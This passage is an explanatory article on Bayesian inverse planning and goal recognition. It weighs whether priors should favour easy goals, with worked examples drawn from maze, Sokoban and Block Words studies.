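# Should models that infer human goals assume that people pursue easy ones?

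## How inverse planning infers a goal from behaviour

Inverse planning is a method for working out someone's goal from their behaviour. An observer, who may be a person or a computer program, starts with a list of possible goals, predicts how someone with each goal would probably behave, and checks which prediction best fits what the actor did. Psychologists use the method as a theory of how people interpret each other's actions. Computer scientists use it in programs that have to recognise what a user, or an intruder on a network, is trying to do. Every version needs a starting assumption about how likely each goal is before the actor has done anything. Most researchers have assumed that all goals are equally likely. An easiness prior instead gives a higher starting probability to goals that take less effort to reach.

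A woman crosses a lobby towards two doors. The left door leads to a library and the right one to a canteen. While she walks straight ahead, an onlooker cannot tell where she is going. When she turns left, the onlooker guesses the library, because someone going to the canteen would have little reason to turn that way.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the onlooker's guess into a calculation:

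P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g)

Here g is one candidate goal. The term on the left is the posterior, the probability that the actor has goal g given the actions so far. P(g) is the goal prior, the probability of g before the observer has seen any action. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with goal g would have taken these actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two factors for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to one.

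Suppose 80% of people heading for the library would bear left at that spot, and 10% of people heading for the canteen would. With equal priors, the probability that someone who bears left is heading for the library is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the onlooker expects nine canteen-goers for every library-goer, as they might at lunchtime, that probability falls to 47%.

The list of possible goals is also an assumption. A goal missing from the list has probability zero whatever the actor does. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points out that Bayesian models of this kind usually use a short, fixed list.

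### From a goal to the probability of an action

To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how people with a given goal choose their actions. The usual model treats the actor as Boltzmann-rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better options but may still choose worse ones.

The calculation begins with the cost to go, which is the cost of the cheapest route to the goal from a given position. For each action open to the actor, the observer adds the cost of that action to the cost to go from wherever the action leads. Call the total Q. Actions on a cheapest route have the lowest Q. A step in the wrong direction has a higher one, because the actor pays for the step and then pays again to undo it. The softmax function converts these totals into probabilities. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) the formula comes, slightly simplified, to

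P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, g))

where s is the actor's present state, a is the action, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. The parameter β sets how strongly the actor favours cheap actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally probable, whatever they cost. As β grows, the cheapest action takes nearly all the probability. The likelihood of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

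For example, an actor stands on an open floor of square tiles and can move one square north, south, east or west. Each move lowers the actor's utility by 1. One door is two squares north, and another is three squares east and three north, six moves away. Each door has a prior probability of 50%, and β is 1.

The actor moves north. For someone heading to the near door, that move has a total cost of 2 and each of the other three moves has a total cost of 4, so the softmax gives north a probability of 0.71. For someone heading to the far door, north and east each have a total cost of 6, while south and west each have a total cost of 8, so north has a probability of 0.44. The posterior for the near door is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.44), or about 62%. The near door has become more likely, even though north is a sensible move toward either door, because someone heading to the far door could just as well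 have gone east.

The actor then moves east. This move is a detour if the goal is the near door, with a probability of 0.10, and a good move if the goal is the far door, again with a probability of 0.44. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 0.068 for the near door and 0.194 for the far one, so the probability that the near door is the goal falls to 26%. With β at 3, it would fall to 1%, because such an actor hardly ever takes a detour. With β at 0, it would stay at 50%.

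Suppose the far door is thirty squares east and thirty north instead of three and three. The probabilities in the example stay the same, because all four totals for that door rise by 54 and the softmax depends only on the differences between them. The likelihood depends on how far the actor strays from a good route, not on how long the route is. An observer with a uniform prior therefore starts by treating a two-step errand and a sixty-step one as equally probable, and the likelihood does not adjust for the difference in length.

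### The maze experiments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow a calculation of this kind. The actor was a dot that could stay put or step in any of eight directions on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. In the models, a diagonal step carried √2 times the penalty of a straight one, a pause carried the same penalty as a straight step, and the penalties stopped at the goal. In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched 99 short animations. They were told that the dots were aliens, each heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

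When the wall was solid, every alien had to go round it, and participants gave A and B similar ratings until the alien had passed the wall and turned. When a gap offered a short cut to B and the alien went round anyway, B's ratings fell relative to A's well before the alien had cleared the wall, because participants took account of the short cut it had not taken.

Baker and colleagues compared three planning models and one simple rule. In M1, the alien has a single fixed goal. M2 allows the goal to change along the way, and M3 allows a subgoal before the final goal. The rule, H, picks the object the alien moved towards in its latest step. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people saw up to four example paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.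 The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, cross-validated so that the more flexible models gain no unfair advantage.

| Model | Judging during the path | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
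| H, latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M2 and H nearly tie in the first column, which is a reason for caution about correlations this high. On most trials, all the models made much the same prediction. The evidence for planning comes largely from a few trials in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the earlier path fitted one better than the other. In one of these, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had gone round the wall and ignored the gap, while H's predictions for the two were about equal. The samples were also small, and people may plan, and expect others to plan, most efficiently in simple mazes.

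Baker and colleagues varied the prior's assumptions about the structure of goals, such as whether goals can change and whether they can have parts. M3 gives complicated goals a lower starting probability than simple ones, so that the model does not infer a subgoal from every small deviation in a path. This penalty depends only on complexity, so a simple goal does not incur it even at the far end of the maze.

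### Plan recognition as planning

AI researchers independently developed a similar approach at about the same time. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) drew on classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions when the starting point and the effect of every action are known. Most earlier plan recognition programs relied on a handwritten library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner instead inferred the goal with slightly modified planning software, which needed only a description of the available actions and a list of possible goals.

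One test keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order. In one example, the actor starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees two moves, from A to B and later from F to G. Both moves appear in at least one optimal route to I and one to K, but in no optimal route to C, so the test rules out C. The test works even if the observer misses the moves in between.

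A test of this kind leaves the surviving goals unranked, and an actor who wastes a single step may fail it for every goal on the list. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced it with probabilities. For each goal G the planner runs twice, once to find the cheapest plan that complies with the observations O and once to find the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs, written Δ, gives the likelihood:

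P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = cost complying with O − cost not complying with O

If including the observed actions raises the cost of a plan for the goal, Δ is positive and the goal explains the behaviour badly. If avoiding those actions raises the cost, Δ is negative and the goal explains the behaviour well. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an actor who wanders across an 11-by-11 grid and finally reaches goal E, one of six. The path doesn't match a lowest-cost plan for any of the goals, so the 2009 test would reject all six. After six steps, the lowest-cost plan for goal A has a cost of about 11.2 if it includes the observed steps and 8.1 if it does not, so Δ is about 3.2. For goal C, Δ is only 0.8, so C ranks above A. By the eleventh step, E is the clear favourite.

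The method did well in tests on six planning problems, from spelling words with blocks to guessing which meal someone is preparing. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the method always ranked the hidden goal first or tied for first once half of the actor's actions were visible. But in four of the six problems, the test behaviour came from optimal plans, which is close to what the method assumes. The formula is also cruder in one respect than the step-by-step softmax, because it counts only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions, Δ is zero and the formula gives even odds of seeing those actions, whereas counting all four plans would give odds of three to one against.

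Δ compares two plans for the same goal, so in this method too a long journey that any plan must make cancels out.

Later criticism has mostly concerned the likelihood. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) objected that people often make bad plans, as well as slipping while carrying out good ones. In their model, the actor searches ahead for a limited time, acts on a partial plan and then searches again. They compared it with a Boltzmann-rational model on ten paths through a maze of doors, keys and gems, six of which were wasteful or failed. The limited planner's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.89, and the Boltzmann-rational model's at 0.51. On one path, the actor turned back to fetch a forgotten key, but the Boltzmann-rational model continued to infer the wrong gem because it treats undoing a step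 as ordinary noise. The human judgements came from only eight people, in what the paper calls a pilot study.

### Why the prior stayed uniform

The goal prior hardly changed through all this. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) observe that Bayesian models of goal recognition have typically assumed a uniform prior and concentrated on the likelihood. The reasons seem practical. Ramírez and Geffner treat the prior as part of the problem description, supplied by the user, and locate the difficulty in defining the likelihood. With equal priors, their ranking of goals depends only on Δ, so testing the method tests the likelihood alone. A uniform prior can also suit the test data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated optimal paths to every candidate goal in each of their domains, so their data gives no reason to assign easier goals a higher prior.

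*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) still follows the convention of a uniform prior, giving the same probability to each of more than a thousand possible meals in a cooking task. Its model still favours shorter plans, but this preference comes from the likelihood and does not have to be built into P(g). The observer does not know how much of the plan the actor has completed, and a longer plan spreads its probability over more possible stopping points, so any particular opening sequence of actions is less probable under it.

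A uniform prior also takes difficulty into account, if only crudely. Classical planning software discards goals that the actor cannot reach, so an observer who spreads probability evenly over the rest has given the impossible goals a probability of zero. Baker and colleagues write the prior as P(Goal | Environment) and use it to limit the candidates to goals that the actor can achieve in that environment.

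### Goal, reward and preference

Whether difficulty should count for more than that depends on what the model is inferring, and the literature often conflates goals, rewards and preferences. A goal is the outcome an actor is pursuing in the present episode. A reward is the value a model assigns to reaching that goal. A preference is how much the actor values an outcome in general, whether or not she is pursuing it now.

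The mathematics makes it easy to conflate goals and rewards. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), as in many such models, the goal determines the reward, so finding one means finding the other. In the simplest version, only reaching the goal earns a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related technique, is used to infer the reward function directly, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes reading other minds as equivalent to it. But a reward function can express that one outcome is worth three times as much as another, which a bare goal cannot do. In Baker's mazes, the alien keeps going until it arrives, and the model has no way to represent a goal that is not worth the effort of reaching it.

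In a sketch of a more general theory, Baker and colleagues treat preferences as lasting across situations, while goals arise afresh in each one. Suppose the woman in the lobby wants coffee and goes to the canteen, although she much prefers the coffee at a café across town. Her goal is the canteen, the reward is whatever a cup of canteen coffee is worth to her this morning, and her preference is for the café. An observer who expects people to choose what is close would guess her goal correctly, but would be wrong to conclude anything about her taste. The claim that people tend to pursue easy goals is therefore about P(g), and does not settle what they value most.

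Zhang and colleagues argue that P(g) should reflect at least one aspect of difficulty, which is solvability, or whether a goal can be reached at all. Solvability is a property of the goal itself and exists before the actor moves. People also seldom spend effort on what they believe to be impossible. Yet their opening example shows the danger of a prior that rules such goals out. A security guard watches someone approach a locked conference room and stand outside it for a long time. The guard may well infer that the person wants to get in, and a prior of zero would make that inference impossible. Most goals, however, are neither trivial nor impossible. One may be two steps away and another sixty, and a uniform prior treats them alike, which leaves open whether P(g) should depend on how hard g is to reach.

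## What an easiness prior is and how ease is measured

An easiness prior gives a goal g a lower probability, P(g), the harder g is to reach. To define one, a researcher must choose how to measure difficulty and how steeply P(g) should fall as difficulty rises. Two research groups have published formulas. Both measure difficulty by the length of the shortest plan that reaches the goal from the actor's starting position, but they use different curves to relate that length to P(g).

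### Three formulas

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, describe a program that reads a written account of a player on an obstacle course and infers which trophy the player wants. A language model turns the account into code, and an inverse planner calculates the probabilities. The goal prior is the reciprocal of the cost:

P(g) ∝ 1 / C(g)

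Here C(g) is the cost of the shortest plan for g. A goal three times as far away gets a third of the probability.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their formula for a choice between two goals, A and B. Each goal first gets a difficulty score,

s(g) = 5 + min(26, opt(g))

where opt(g) is the number of steps on the shortest path to g. The prior for A is then B's share of the total difficulty:

P(A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B))

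The 5 represents the mental effort that any goal requires, such as studying the map and finding the goal on it. The 26 caps the path length. Zhang and colleagues chose both numbers for a study of how people guess goals in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which players push boxes around a warehouse.

The two formulas are closer than they look. Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by s(A) × s(B) gives

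P(A) = (1/s(A)) / (1/s(A) + 1/s(B))

which is the reciprocal formula with s in place of C. As long as no path is longer than 26 steps, Zhang's prior is therefore Ying's prior with 5 added to every cost. The added constant weakens the preference for the nearer goal. If A is 5 steps away and B is 15, A gets 0.75 with no constant, 0.67 with a constant of 5 and 0.54 with a constant of 50. A very large constant brings the prior back to uniform.

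A third possibility is to use the exponential curve from the softmax:

P(g) ∝ exp(−β C(g))

Ying and colleagues use an exponential of this kind for the player's individual steps, but not for the goal prior. As a goal prior, it describes an actor who chooses among goals the way a Boltzmann-rational actor chooses a step, when the goals are equally valuable and differ only in the effort they take. Its β can differ from the β in the likelihood. With two goals, 5 and 15 steps away, and β at 1, the prior gives the nearer goal a probability above 0.9999.

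The table gives the probability of the nearer goal under each formula.

| Steps to the two goals | Zhang and colleagues | Reciprocal, 1/C | Exponential, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 0.67 | 0.75 | over 0.9999 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 25 and 35 | 0.51 | 0.58 | over 0.9999 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 15 | 0.80 | undefined | over 0.9999 | 0.82 |
| 5 and unreachable | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

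The reciprocal depends on the ratio between the costs, so goals 1 and 3 steps away get the same relative probabilities as goals 5 and 15 steps away. The exponential depends on the difference, so ten extra steps matter as much on a long walk as on a short one. For walking, the reciprocal seems closer to common sense. Someone who would not cross a room for a better cup of coffee might hardly notice the same few steps at the end of a half-hour walk. The reciprocal also gives the same prior in steps or metres, whereas changing units requires resetting β in the exponential and the constant 5 in Zhang's formula.

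Neither study shows which curve is right. Zhang and colleagues tested only one easiness formula, and Ying and colleagues compared their whole program with language models but not with a version of the program that had a uniform prior. The reciprocal has not become standard either. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), which shares authors with the NIPE paper, describes an assistant that infers its user's goal from actions and instructions, starting from a uniform prior.

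### Impossible goals as very hard ones

An unreachable goal has no shortest path, and if a planner records the length as infinite, the reciprocal and exponential formulas both give the goal a probability of zero. The ceiling of 26 in Zhang's formula prevents this by giving an impossible goal a score of 31, the same as the hardest solvable goal in the study. Suppose the security guard's visitor could be heading for a lounge five steps away or the locked conference room. The lounge scores 10 and the conference room 31, so the conference room has a prior of 24%, and the guard can still infer that the visitor wants to enter it.

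The reasoning behind this is that an impossible goal may be an extreme case of a difficult one. The behaviour of Zhang's participants gives this idea some support. Before guessing anyone else's goals, they tried to solve the Sokoban maps themselves, and could press a button if they thought a map had no solution. On the impossible maps, they pursued the unreachable goal for about 15 steps on average before they realised, although a few saw the problem before moving.

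The ceiling is less convincing as a general rule, because it depends on which other goals the researcher includes. If the hardest solvable goal were 200 steps away and the ceiling rose to match, the locked room's prior would drop from 24% to about 5%, although nothing about the visitor, the room or the lounge had changed. The ceiling and the constant together also limit how strongly the prior can favor an easy goal, so even a goal one step away gets only 84% when the only alternative is impossible.

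### What counts as effort

Path length is easy to compute and works well for an actor crossing an open floor. But people also avoid steep climbs, danger and mental effort. Liu and Spelke (2017), for example, studied infants' expectations about physical effort by varying the height of a jump. A planner can penalize any of these, provided that someone decides how much weight each one gets. *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, which describes a robot that learns tasks from a few demonstrations, measures how much the demonstrator's position and grip change from one moment to the next, and adds a penalty for the length of the plan. The size of that penalty determines how much extra movement is worth accepting for a shorter plan.

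Mental effort is harder to measure, and even a short plan may take a lot of it. A Sokoban player can push a box but never pull it, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, put 35 puzzles online, each with four boxes in a maze of similar size. Nearly 300 people solved at least one, and players spent a total of 785 hours on them. The researchers measured a puzzle's difficulty by the median time that successful players took, which ranged from one minute to almost an hour. In a longer account of the experiment, *Human Problem Solving*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2010) report that fewer people solved the puzzles that took longer, with a correlation of −0.95.

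They then looked for puzzle features that predict difficulty. In the table, the ordinary correlation measures how closely a feature and solving time follow a straight line, and the rank correlation compares only the order of the puzzles on each.

| Feature of the puzzle | Correlation with solving time | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible positions | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Length of the shortest solution | 0.30 | 0.47 |
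| Moves in that solution that go against getting boxes nearer their targets | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Moves needed, counting a run of pushes on one box as one move | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Moves needed, counting a run of pushes within one group of boxes as one move | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Steps taken by a simulated player | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The length of the shortest solution has a correlation of 0.30 with solving time, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. With only 35 puzzles, that correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

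The measure based on groups of boxes does much better. It splits the four boxes into the two groups that give the lowest count, and shows how far a player can deal with one group at a time. Players typically took three minutes to solve a puzzle that needs two such moves and 54 minutes to solve one that needs seven.

The simulated player wanders through the puzzle's positions, avoiding any from which the puzzle can't be solved. Each available move gets a score equal to the player's distance from the solution, plus a bonus of 25 if the move brings the solution closer. The player picks each move with probability proportional to its score. If one move leads closer and one leads away, the player picks the closer one 60% of the time when 50 moves from the solution, and 86% of the time when five moves from it. Real players also wandered at first and then finished quickly. The average number of steps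 the simulation needs accounts for 58% of the variation in solving time. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the bonus that best fitted these same puzzles.

Evidence from other puzzles is mixed. Jarušek and Pelánek (2011), in *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles*, studied more than 100 puzzles and again concluded that solution length does not easily capture difficulty. Pelánek's *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles by a Computational Model* found that the difficulty of Sudoku comes from how complex the individual deductions are and how they depend on one another. But in Rush Hour, where the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them, *Why Is This So Hard* found that the length of the best solution was the only measure of the puzzle's full set of positions that influenced difficulty. The positions that players explored were also informative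 about difficulty.

A computer's search effort can be a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a person. Baghal (2026), in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion*, rates puzzles by the number of positions a solving program examines before it finds a solution. Jarušek and Pelánek point out that a simple program can quickly solve some small Sokoban puzzles that take people hours.

Despite these results, path length may still be the right cost for a goal prior. The prior concerns which goals people take up, and people take up a goal before they know how long it will take. A player can see that a target is close without knowing that reaching it will take 50 minutes of thought. Path length might therefore predict which goals people attempt even where it is a poor predictor of how well they do. In Zhang's study, path length and thinking effort are hard to separate. On maps with one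 easy and one hard goal, participants solving the puzzle themselves paused at the key step for an average of 2.8 seconds when they had the easy goal and 7.8 seconds when they had the hard one. An observer who favours the easy goal on such a map could be responding to the shorter path or to the smaller amount of thought required.

### When the list of goals is open

So far the actor has had two or three possible goals, all chosen by the researcher. An easiness prior causes problems without such a list. Before the woman in the lobby has moved, her easiest possible goal is to stay where she is, which takes no effort. The reciprocal formula then divides by zero, and the exponential formula gives this goal more weight than any other. Zhang's formula, extended to any number of goals by weighting each one by 1/s, makes standing still four times as likely as going to a door 15 steps away.

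Once she starts walking, standing still becomes a less likely goal, but stopping on the next tile is now a very easy goal that fits everything she has done. How much probability such goals take from the doors depends on the shape of the prior's curve and on how many goals there are at each distance. On an open floor of square tiles, 4d tiles are d steps away, so four are one step away and eight are two steps away. If every tile is a possible goal, the exponential prior with β at 1 puts about 21% of its probability on the tile she occupies and another 31% on the four beside it. The reciprocal prior favors nearby tiles much less strongly, if it leaves out her own tile. Each of the 4d tiles at distance d has a weight of 1/d, so every distance has the same total weight. If her goal can be any tile up to 50 steps away, it has a 20% chance of being within ten steps, compared with 4% under a uniform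 prior.

Both curves still spread their probability over tiles, though people rarely cross a lobby to stand on a particular tile. The researcher's list normally avoids this problem by including only things someone might want, such as doors and trophies. Ease is a reason to choose one worthwhile goal over another, but it does not make a goal worthwhile, so a prior based on ease alone cannot distinguish worthwhile goals from those that are merely easy.

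A long list also makes the prior slow to compute, because a planner has to find the shortest plan for every goal on it. In the worst case, even deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution can take exponential time, as Baghal explains.

Researchers who work with open sets of goals therefore look for ways to generate a few plausible candidates. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game called Block Words, in which an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess it. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, so each round has between 145 and 807 possible answers.

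The model keeps only a handful of guesses. After each move, it proposes new words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together. It then uses inverse planning to give more weight to words that fit the actions, and discards most of the poor ones. For instance, if the blocks I, N and K are in a stack, the model may propose "pink". If the actor then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the actor would have to take the T off to use the P.

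In an experiment with 100 people, this model matched human guesses better than either of its parts did. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of guesses from 0 to 1. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The model scored 0.35 against people when it kept just two guesses, compared with 0.31 for a full Bayesian calculation over every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for letter statistics alone. These margins are small, but the model's lead over letter statistics was wider in rounds where the letters suggested words that the actions made implausible. In those rounds, the model scored 0.39 and letter statistics scored about 0.33.

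The goal prior in this model depends on how common each word is in English, whereas an easiness prior would favour short words and words that are nearly finished. The model excludes the trivial goal of leaving the blocks alone, because every goal must be a word. Even so, a preference for goals close to completion could enter through the proposals, which build on what the actor has already stacked. The model corrects for this by dividing each new guess's weight by the probability of proposing it. But the correction only affects words that have been proposed, and with two guesses at a time the model will miss many. Some of people's apparent preference for easy goals might likewise come from which goals occur to them.

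The goals in Block Words are limited to words in a dictionary. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), participants invented their own goals. They launched a ball into a scene of bins, portals and conveyor belts, made up a game with a scoring system, and demonstrated it at least six times. The researchers translated 394 of these games into short computer programs that award points for a shot. To infer which game someone was playing, they calculated the score of every possible shot under each candidate program and checked which program best explained the demonstrations.

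The method picked the right game from sets of two to eight well above chance. But the researchers supplied each set, put no prior on the games, and left inventing candidate goals to future work. The language of their programs can express an almost unlimited range of goals, including a game that awards ten points for any shot, which makes a sensible prior more important.

### When people take a movement as the goal

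An observer can always suppose that an actor simply wanted to make the movements they made. This goal fits the behaviour perfectly and never requires an extra step, so an unrestricted easiness prior should strongly favour it. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, investigated when adults infer that the movements themselves are the goal.

In their first experiment, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump, slide to one side and back, jump again, and slide to the other side. Some saw Tim do this among coloured balls and boxes, so that he appeared to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said that sorting was his intention. The others saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 out of 102 said that he intended to make the movements themselves. The goals people named were also related to what they expected next. Of the 43 people who had named only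 a movement goal, 36 gave predictions that fitted the pattern continuing. About half of those who had thought of an outside goal, such as reaching for something, did the same.

In a second experiment, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw this said the movement was his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

The third experiment is the most directly relevant to easy goals. Tim held a star, some distance from a box with a star on it. In one version he jumped twice towards the box and stopped short of it. Jumping twice was the easier goal because he had already done it, while putting the star in the box would have taken more effort. But none of the 30 viewers said that he wanted to jump, and 28 said that he wanted to do something outside himself, such as put the star in the box. When he jumped towards the box and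 then away again, 10 out of 30 said that the movement was the goal. Further jumps back and forth made little difference, with 10 to 13 out of 30 giving that answer.

People therefore do not choose the easiest goal that fits. They seem to consider movement itself as a goal only when it is deliberate and an inefficient way to achieve anything else. Some viewers may have thought of jumping as a goal but found it too obvious to mention, though that would not easily explain why at least a third of them mentioned it once Tim had doubled back.

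Schachner and Carey explain the pattern by the number of possible movement goals. If an observer gives half of the prior to movement goals and divides the other half equally among three objects, each object gets about 17%. With four directions, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six steps, so each sequence gets only about 0.012%. If an actor heading for one of the objects would take the observed path 5% of the time, that object is about 68 times as likely as the matching movement goal, even though the movement goal predicts the path exactly. If the path doubles back so much that someone heading for the object would take it only once in a million times, the movement goal becomes about 700 times as likely as the object. Each movement goal starts out less likely than each object because the prior is divided among so many movement goals, and the fact that they take little effort does not make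 up for this.

*Beyond rationality* reports that people quickly learn an individual's quirks of movement and discount them when inferring that person's goal, so observers do not always need a separate goal to explain an odd movement.

The goals that seem plausible may also change with experience. Schachner and Carey suggest that young infants, who cannot yet fetch things, might start with a higher prior on movement goals and later learn that outside goals are more common. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) found that three-month-olds did not at first expect a reach to be for an object rather than a place, but soon learned which of the two a particular person was reaching for.

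### Easy goals and simple goals

A goal is easy if it has a short plan and simple if it has a short description. Ease and simplicity often go together, but neither is a reliable measure of the other. Solving a Sokoban puzzle is a simple goal, since "get every box onto a target" describes it completely, but the shortest solution can be very long. Touching the table twice with the left hand, once with the right, and then picking up the nearer pencil takes longer to describe, but someone sitting at the table can do it in a few seconds.

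Adding an alternative with "or" makes a goal's description longer but doesn't make the goal harder. One of Davidson's participants made up a game in which the goal was to get the ball into a bin or touch every conveyor belt. This goal takes longer to describe than either half alone, but it is no harder than the easier half, because achieving either one is enough. If "and" replaced "or", the description would be about the same length, but the goal would be at least as hard as the harder half.

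Davidson and colleagues measured complexity and difficulty separately across their games. Games with more scoring conditions had a slightly larger proportion of shots that earned points (correlation 0.22), probably because players often added conditions as bonuses. After trying their own games, players reported more difficulty when the top score required more precise aim (correlation also 0.22). Both correlations are weak, but neither supports treating a long description as a sign of a hard goal.

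Moving the actor therefore distinguishes an easiness prior from a prior that favours simple goals, such as the one in Baker's M3 model. If the woman enters the lobby by a side entrance next to the canteen, the canteen becomes an easier goal and the library a harder one. The descriptions of both goals stay the same length, so only the easiness prior changes.

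## How the prior combines with observed actions

A few informative steps by the actor can outweigh a strong prior. How long the prior keeps its influence depends on how steeply it falls with distance, on β, and on whether the actions distinguish between the goals.

### How quickly actions outweigh the prior

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. If the first goal has a probability of 75% and the second 25%, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the first. Each observed action multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, the probability of that action under the first goal divided by its probability under the second.

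Suppose the woman from the lobby is standing in a corridor, with the canteen five steps to her left and the library fifteen steps to her right. The reciprocal prior, 1/C, favours the canteen by 3 to 1. She takes one step to the right. With β at 1 and a cost of 1 per step, 88% of library-goers and 12% of canteen-goers would do the same. The likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4, because a wrong step adds 2 to the cost of the journey. The library is now the more likely goal, with a probability of 71%, which rises to 95% after a second step to the right and 99% after a third.

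About ln(R) / (2β) steps in the other direction therefore cancel a prior of R to 1. If β is 0.1, each step changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2, and overturning the same 3-to-1 prior takes six steps. An exponential prior is much harder to overturn. With its β at 1, it favours the canteen by about 22,000 to 1, and the woman has to take five steps to the right before the odds are even.

Actions that are equally probable under both goals don't change the odds. If the canteen is five steps to her right and the library is fifteen steps in the same direction, every step as far as the canteen door is equally probable under either goal, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 until she goes in or walks past. The choice of prior affects the observer's guess most in cases like this, because the actions provide no evidence to correct it.

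The prior also matters again when the actor takes up a new goal. The M2 model from the maze experiments allows the goal to change after any step. Suppose the chance of a change is 10% per step and the new goal comes from the same 3-to-1 prior. The confidence of an observer who is 99% sure of the library should then fall to about 92% before the next step. If a new goal were drawn from the prior at every step, as in the latest-step rule H, the observer would start again from 3 to 1 each time, and a step to the right could never raise the probability of the library above 71%.

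An observer with an easiness prior has to recalculate it for each new goal, because the distances have changed. When the woman leaves the library on her next errand, the canteen is twenty steps away. If the prior is wrong, it will mislead the observer at the start of every errand, no matter how many they have already watched. They can avoid this only by revising the prior itself to fit the goals people turned out to have.

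### A prior that cancels the route

After five steps to the right, the woman in the corridor is ten steps from each door, and under the exponential prior the two doors are equally likely to be her goal. They would also be equally likely if she had started at that spot, so the prior has cancelled out all the evidence from her walk.

The reason is clearest if the actor chooses a whole path at once, with a probability that falls exponentially as the path's cost rises. With β at 1,

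P(path | g) = exp(−cost of path) / Σ exp(−cost of path′)

where the sum runs over every path from the start to g. Call that sum exp(−V_g(start)). V_g is a version of the cost to go that takes all the paths into account, and it is close to the cost of the cheapest path when that path is much cheaper than the rest. The observer has seen only the beginning of the actor's path. Adding up the probabilities of every way of finishing it gives

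P(path so far | g) = exp(−cost so far − V_g(now) + V_g(start))

The cost so far plus the cost still to come, minus the cost at the outset, is the length of the detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa derived this likelihood in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) for a robot that has to guess which object its operator is reaching for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a simplified version, with the lowest-cost path in place of V_g, as one of their baselines.

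Now suppose the goal prior is exponential too, so that P(g) ∝ exp(−V_g(start)). Multiplying it by the likelihood removes V_g(start). The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it drops out when the observer makes the probabilities add up to one. What remains is

P(g | path so far) ∝ exp(−V_g(now))

The posterior depends only on how far each goal is from the actor's current position. Two people who reach the same square by different routes get the same posterior, even if one has just walked past a goal and the other has been heading straight for it.

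Together, the prior and the likelihood give each combination of a goal and a path a probability proportional to exp(−total cost). This describes an actor who chooses from a single list of all paths to all goals, and prefers those with lower total cost. Once she has travelled part of the way, every path still on the list begins with the steps she has taken, so the cost of those steps does not affect the goals' relative probabilities.

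The cancellation is exact only if the prior and the likelihood have the same β. If the prior's β is smaller, the route still has some influence. The step-by-step softmax likelihood also depends on how many good moves were available at each point, so the cancellation it gives is only approximate on an open floor.

### Alice and the three trophies

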